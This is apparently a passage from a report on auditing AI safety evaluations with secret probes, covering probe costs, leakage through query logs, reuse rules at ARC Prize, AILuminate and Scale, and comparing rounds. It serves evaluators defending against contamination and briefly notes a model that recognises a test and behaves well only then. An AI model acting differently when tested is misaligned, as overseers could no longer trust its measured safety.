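| Written question | $75 | $22,000 | $1.1 million |
| Agent task, cheap | $200 | $60,000 | $2.9 million |
| Agent task, expensive | $2,000 | $600,000 | $29 million |
| Expensive agent task, exclusive at five times the price | $10,000 | $3 million | $144 million |
| Task worth 80 hours of expert work | $24,000 | $7.2 million | $344 million |

A national institute could easily afford new written questions every quarter, but it could hardly afford 14,352 two-week tasks. It could run 59 of those tasks in one category for about $1.4 million, but would reliably catch only faults with a rate of 5% or more. It could also build one replica and write hundreds of tasks for it, spreading the $300,000 cost over many probes. But a company that logged the first session would know the replica, even if it had never seen the later tasks.

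Automation can cut the price sharply. *The Training Grounds* (2026) cites an average of about $4 per environment for AutoEnv, a system that uses AI to write them. At that price, 14,352 environments would cost about $57,000. However, tasks from one generator may be so similar that they amount to far fewer distinct tasks, and a company with access to the same generator could practise on its output. The institute would also have to run the generator on its own machines. Quality is also a concern, since a researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many quickly generated copies of websites were too buggy to be useful.

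### Why reuse looks safer than it is

At these prices, reusing probes is tempting. Suppose each run leaks a given probe with probability 0.1. The chance that it stays secret through six runs is

$$(1-0.1)^6 \approx 0.53$$

About 159 of the 300 probes should then still be secret. This would be a useful estimate if each probe leaked independently of the others. The number of secret probes would almost always be between about 142 and 176, and the institute would still have a weakened but working test.

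However, a query log captures the whole set at once, so the company has either all 300 probes or none, depending on whether it keeps the log. After six runs, there is a 53% chance that every probe is secret and a 47% chance that none is. The average number of secret probes is still 159, but the actual number is always 300 or 0, and the institute has no direct way to tell which.

The formula also treats runs as independent, although a company that logs one run will probably log them all. If the chance that the company keeps logs at all is 0.1, the set survives six runs with probability 0.9. With a rival state, the chance of logging may be close to 1, in which case the first run would almost certainly expose the set. In both cases, nearly all the risk comes from the first run, so limiting later runs would do little to protect the probes.

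Reuse makes more sense when the tested party wants others to believe its score. ARC Prize reuses its semi-private tasks for about a year and limits how many systems it tests, partly to reduce the tasks' exposure. When someone submits an open-source system, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the results on public and semi-private tasks differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

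This check can reject uncontaminated systems and accept contaminated ones. If a system solves half of the 120 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the standard error of its score is about 4.6 points, so it could easily fall outside the 3-point limit by chance. A system trained on both sets could stay within the limit.

### Reserve sets and first encounters

Ghosh and colleagues describe AILuminate's confidential official set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 in each category, which MLCommons reuses to grade one system after another. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a system does worse on the newly added prompts, its developer may have tuned it to the older ones.

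The 2026 pilot with Google drew on these unused prompts. Trask and colleagues report that the suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms and that MLCommons did not share them widely even within its own working groups. If the verifier uses each prompt only once and needs 14,352 a year, 12,000 prompts would last ten months.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs leaderboards, limits exposure with the entry rule mentioned earlier. Scale (2024) announced that a model would normally qualify for a leaderboard only the first time its developer had any model tested on the prompts. It made exceptions for major launches where it considered the risk low, but those models would appear in grey with a warning.

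The rule was still in place in October 2026, when Scale Labs stated that models could appear only the first time an organisation encountered the prompts. In practice, the rule seems looser than that, because Scale's leaderboard for restructuring software listed both Claude Fable 5 and the newer Fable 5.1, from the same developer. Scale may have made an exception, or may not apply the rule to every leaderboard, since some use public datasets.

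Counting encounters separately for each developer requires fewer probes, because the institute can use the same set once on each developer. It could test five companies with the same 300 probes on the same afternoon. But if it tested them a week apart, the first company could pass the probes to the other four, and its government could order it to. Between rival states, counting all the companies in one country as a single tested party is therefore safer.

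### When the company knows the subject but not the question

After a few rounds of single-use probes, the company knows roughly what the institute asks about. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models what a developer does with this kind of knowledge. In their game, a "task" can be a whole kind of work, such as answering chemistry questions. The evaluator announces how it will choose the tasks, the developer trains its model, and the evaluator then draws tasks and publishes a score.

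If the evaluator announces a fixed list, the developer has no reason to train for anything else. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random from a secret list, the developer's best choice of model is

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{f \sim \tilde{\pi}}[f(\theta)]$$

Here $f(\theta)$ is the score of model $\theta$ on task $f$, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is the developer's belief about how likely each task is to come up. The developer spreads its effort over everything it believes might be on the test, which can include subjects the evaluator has never thought of.

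In the example, the company knows that the institute will disguise questions about laboratory procedures, but not which procedures or disguises it will use. The best preparation may be to make the model careful with all such questions, which is what the institute wants. However, the game assumes that a company can raise its score only by really improving the model, so it does not cover a company that recognises the test and behaves well only then.

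The developer also learns from each draw. Truong and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the upper limit on the harm from this learning is proportional to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

after $t$ rounds with $k$ tasks in each, where $N$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks in all, showing four per round brings this fraction to 9% after ten rounds, and showing 32 brings it to 44%. Showing fewer tasks slows the leak, but makes the score noisier, because its variance is roughly proportional to $1/k$.

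Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds of the game, using tasks based on results from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The harm kept growing when the evaluator drew from the same range of tasks, but it rose and then fell when the evaluator looked for gaps in its coverage and filled them. Real evaluators may struggle to fill gaps fast enough. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of AI tests run by Stanford University, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

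Single use therefore reveals more of an institute's style than reuse does. An institute that reuses its set shows the company the same 300 probes each time, while one that discards 14,352 probes a year gives the company a large and growing sample. The old probes would be less useful to the company if the institute brought in new authors, formats and topics instead of changing only the wording.

### Comparing one round with the next

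Suppose a model passes 80% of the first 300 probes, and its successor passes 74% of the next 300. The new model may be worse, the new probes may be harder, or the drop may be due to chance. Two such scores can easily differ by up to 6.7 points even when the models are equally good and the probes equally hard.

The institute can avoid systematic differences in difficulty by writing 1,200 probes at once and dividing them at random into four sets of 300. MLCommons similarly drew its practice and official sets at random from one pool. The later sets stay secret until they are used, so matching the sets this way exposes no additional probes. However, the stored probes become dated, and random division does not remove the effect of chance. Kaur calculates that a verifier would need about 3,700 independent probes per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the violation rate from 1% to 0.5%.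 By comparison, 299 probes are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation when the rate is 1%.

Another method is to repeat some probes. The institute could include 60 of the old 300 in the next test and use them to judge whether the 240 new ones are harder. But the company could train on the 60 between rounds, which could distort the whole score. Suppose the old model passed 80% of the 60 in the first test, and the new model passes 95% of them but only 80% of the 240. If the old probes are still secret, the model has improved and the new probes are harder. If the company trained on the old probes, the model may not have improved at all, and adjusting for harder new probes would give it a higher score because of that training.

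The institute can also compare the difficulty of the old and new sets without showing any old probes to the company, by running both sets on an open-weight model on its own machines. If that model fails 20% of the old set and 26% of the new one, the new set is probably harder. AILuminate also uses reference models, in its case to grade systems. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a system is "Very Good" if its violation rate is no more than half the reference's, and "Poor" if its rate is at least three times the reference's. The top grade, "Excellent", instead requires a rate of no more than 0.1%. The reference comes from the two best-scoring small open-weight systems, so the standard rises as those improve. To track changes over time, the institute should keep the same reference model.

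A reference model is only a rough guide, because probes that are hard for one model may be easy for another. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the testing company PRISM Eval found that attacks that worked on one AI system were often less effective on others.

The most direct comparison is to run the new probes on the company's old model as well as the new one. Both models then answer the same 300 questions in the same window, and the company sees nothing it would not have seen anyway. The company would have to keep the old model available, and an inspector could check its weights against the commitment from the previous round. The institute would still need to confirm that the old model was the one answering, since the company could make its new model look better by substituting a worse model for the old one.

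Without such a link, it is safer not to compare the rounds. MLCommons requires developers who cite results from a retired version of AILuminate to label them "obsolete" and to say that nobody should use them to assess safety.
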